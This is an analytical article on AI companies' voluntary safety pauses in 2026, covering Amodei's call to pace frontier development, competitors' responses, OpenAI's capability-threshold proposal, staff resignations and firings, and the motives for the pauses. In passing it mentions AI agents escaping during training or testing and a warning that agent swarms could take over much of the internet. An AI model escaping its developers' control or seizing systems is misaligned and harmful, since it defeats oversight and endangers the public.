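The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, but their companies took different courses. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company did appropriate testing and was working with others "to establish norms and build public confidence". Those assurances are harder to check than a pause with start and end dates.

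A Meta spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* that Meta had updated its standards for training, evaluating and releasing its most capable models and was refining how its board oversees the company. Such changes may matter, but Meta would be judging its own compliance.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow. He said companies could, however, keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would do little about agents that escape during training or testing, as they did in the incidents that prompted the debate. In October, xAI didn't answer AP's questions about its safety measures.

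As with their earlier safety frameworks, developers under the same federal policy chose very different degrees of caution.

### Can one company slow down alone?

Amodei thinks that a company can adopt evaluators on its own but that slowing frontier development requires coordination. In November he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead.

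A slowdown by one company also leaves the danger from the others in place. Suppose six developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 11 per cent, and it is still almost 10 per cent if one developer stops completely.

In his September 13 reply, Sacks also said that Amodei's motives weren't purely altruistic, because AI companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, The Straits Times reported. His point that a worried company needs nobody's permission to slow down is correct but incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused without asking the government, and a company that thinks its own model is about to cause serious harm should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

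But this doesn't answer Amodei's argument about the other five developers. Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally challenging and need government support, so competitors may need the government's permission to slow down together. Because laws take time to pass, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

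Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also gave a reason to think one company can achieve more than his argument for coordination suggests. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. The evaluator pledge did spread quickly to OpenAI, but it is less of a burden than a delay, and a practice that makes a company lose its lead will probably spread much less easily.

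OpenAI made a similar complaint on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they didn't know whether rivals followed comparable standards. They proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. They prefer to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

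OpenAI published its own perplexity figures as a first step, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while its model became more dangerous. OpenAI's proposal also left open who would enforce the thresholds.

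In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes harm more likely but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains from a slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions, which is a reason to let someone else set its terms.

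### Objections from OpenAI's own staff

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. After resigning in autumn 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over". OpenAI had long released models and strengthened safeguards as problems appeared, which he thought was becoming too dangerous as models grew more capable. He wanted layered protections like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*.

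OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its conduct in August and September supports that claim, but each month's changes followed a separate escape, which is close to the trial and error that Robinson described. Gulf News relayed a report that OpenAI had in August disbanded the team that assessed its models' risks. OpenAI said other teams had taken over the work.

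Robinson told AP that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law", but he also argued that rules alone wouldn't fix the problem, because companies have to change how they develop models. His experience makes him a well-informed critic, though without the records he saw, outsiders can't test his central judgement that OpenAI takes too little care.

OpenAI also fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had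 fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI denied this. It said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It didn't publish the evidence. The researchers' public posts fit either account. In September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. This suggests the company tolerated criticism, but he lost his job within weeks.

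The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know which details count as a breach has a reason to tell evaluators less. The researchers warned that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". On October 14, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help too, and OpenAI could adopt them without waiting for Congress.

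### Responsibility or reaction?

After the September signing of the White House accord, which has no legal force, President Trump said he was "seeing tremendous self-policing". Some evidence supports this. OpenAI stopped training and held back a model, and Anthropic postponed one, though no federal rule required them to. These two companies, among the strongest developers, accepted delays while the president was telling them that America must not slow down.

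The less flattering reading is that developers were reacting to pressure after things had already gone wrong. That reading fits OpenAI's pauses well. Anthropic's pretraining delay is a partial exception, since the company said no incident had prompted it, though it came after months of incidents across the industry. A defender of leaving the rules unchanged can fairly reply that companies learned from failures that did little damage. That argument holds only as long as the first failure of each kind is small. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might take over much of the internet.

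Fear of liability probably played some part in the pauses. If Sacks is right that it motivated the companies, that supports the view that existing law already makes developers careful. But it also means the pauses aren't evidence that goodwill is enough.

The prospect of legislation doesn't explain the early pauses well. In September a binding federal rule seemed unlikely, because the president had refused one and the House was in recess until after the election. By late November a rule seemed more likely. Democrats had won Congress and promised subpoenas, and more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, Lau and colleagues reported. But Anthropic was asking for binding rules, including a power for officials to stop its training, so it wasn't simply trying to prevent them. It may have hoped to shape a law it expected anyway.

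It is harder to tell whether developers acted out of conscience or in response to public alarm and investors. Some critics told AP that the executives' essays seemed aimed at investors and the midterm elections. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and their price rose 5 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. A careful company might therefore be able to delay somewhat longer than its executives think.

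These motives can all operate at once, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed. The completed pauses lasted days or weeks and ended when the developer itself judged its safeguards sufficient. In January, Anthropic will likewise decide whether its own safeguards are good enough. Its evaluators can publish their disagreement, subject to redactions, but they cannot stop the run.
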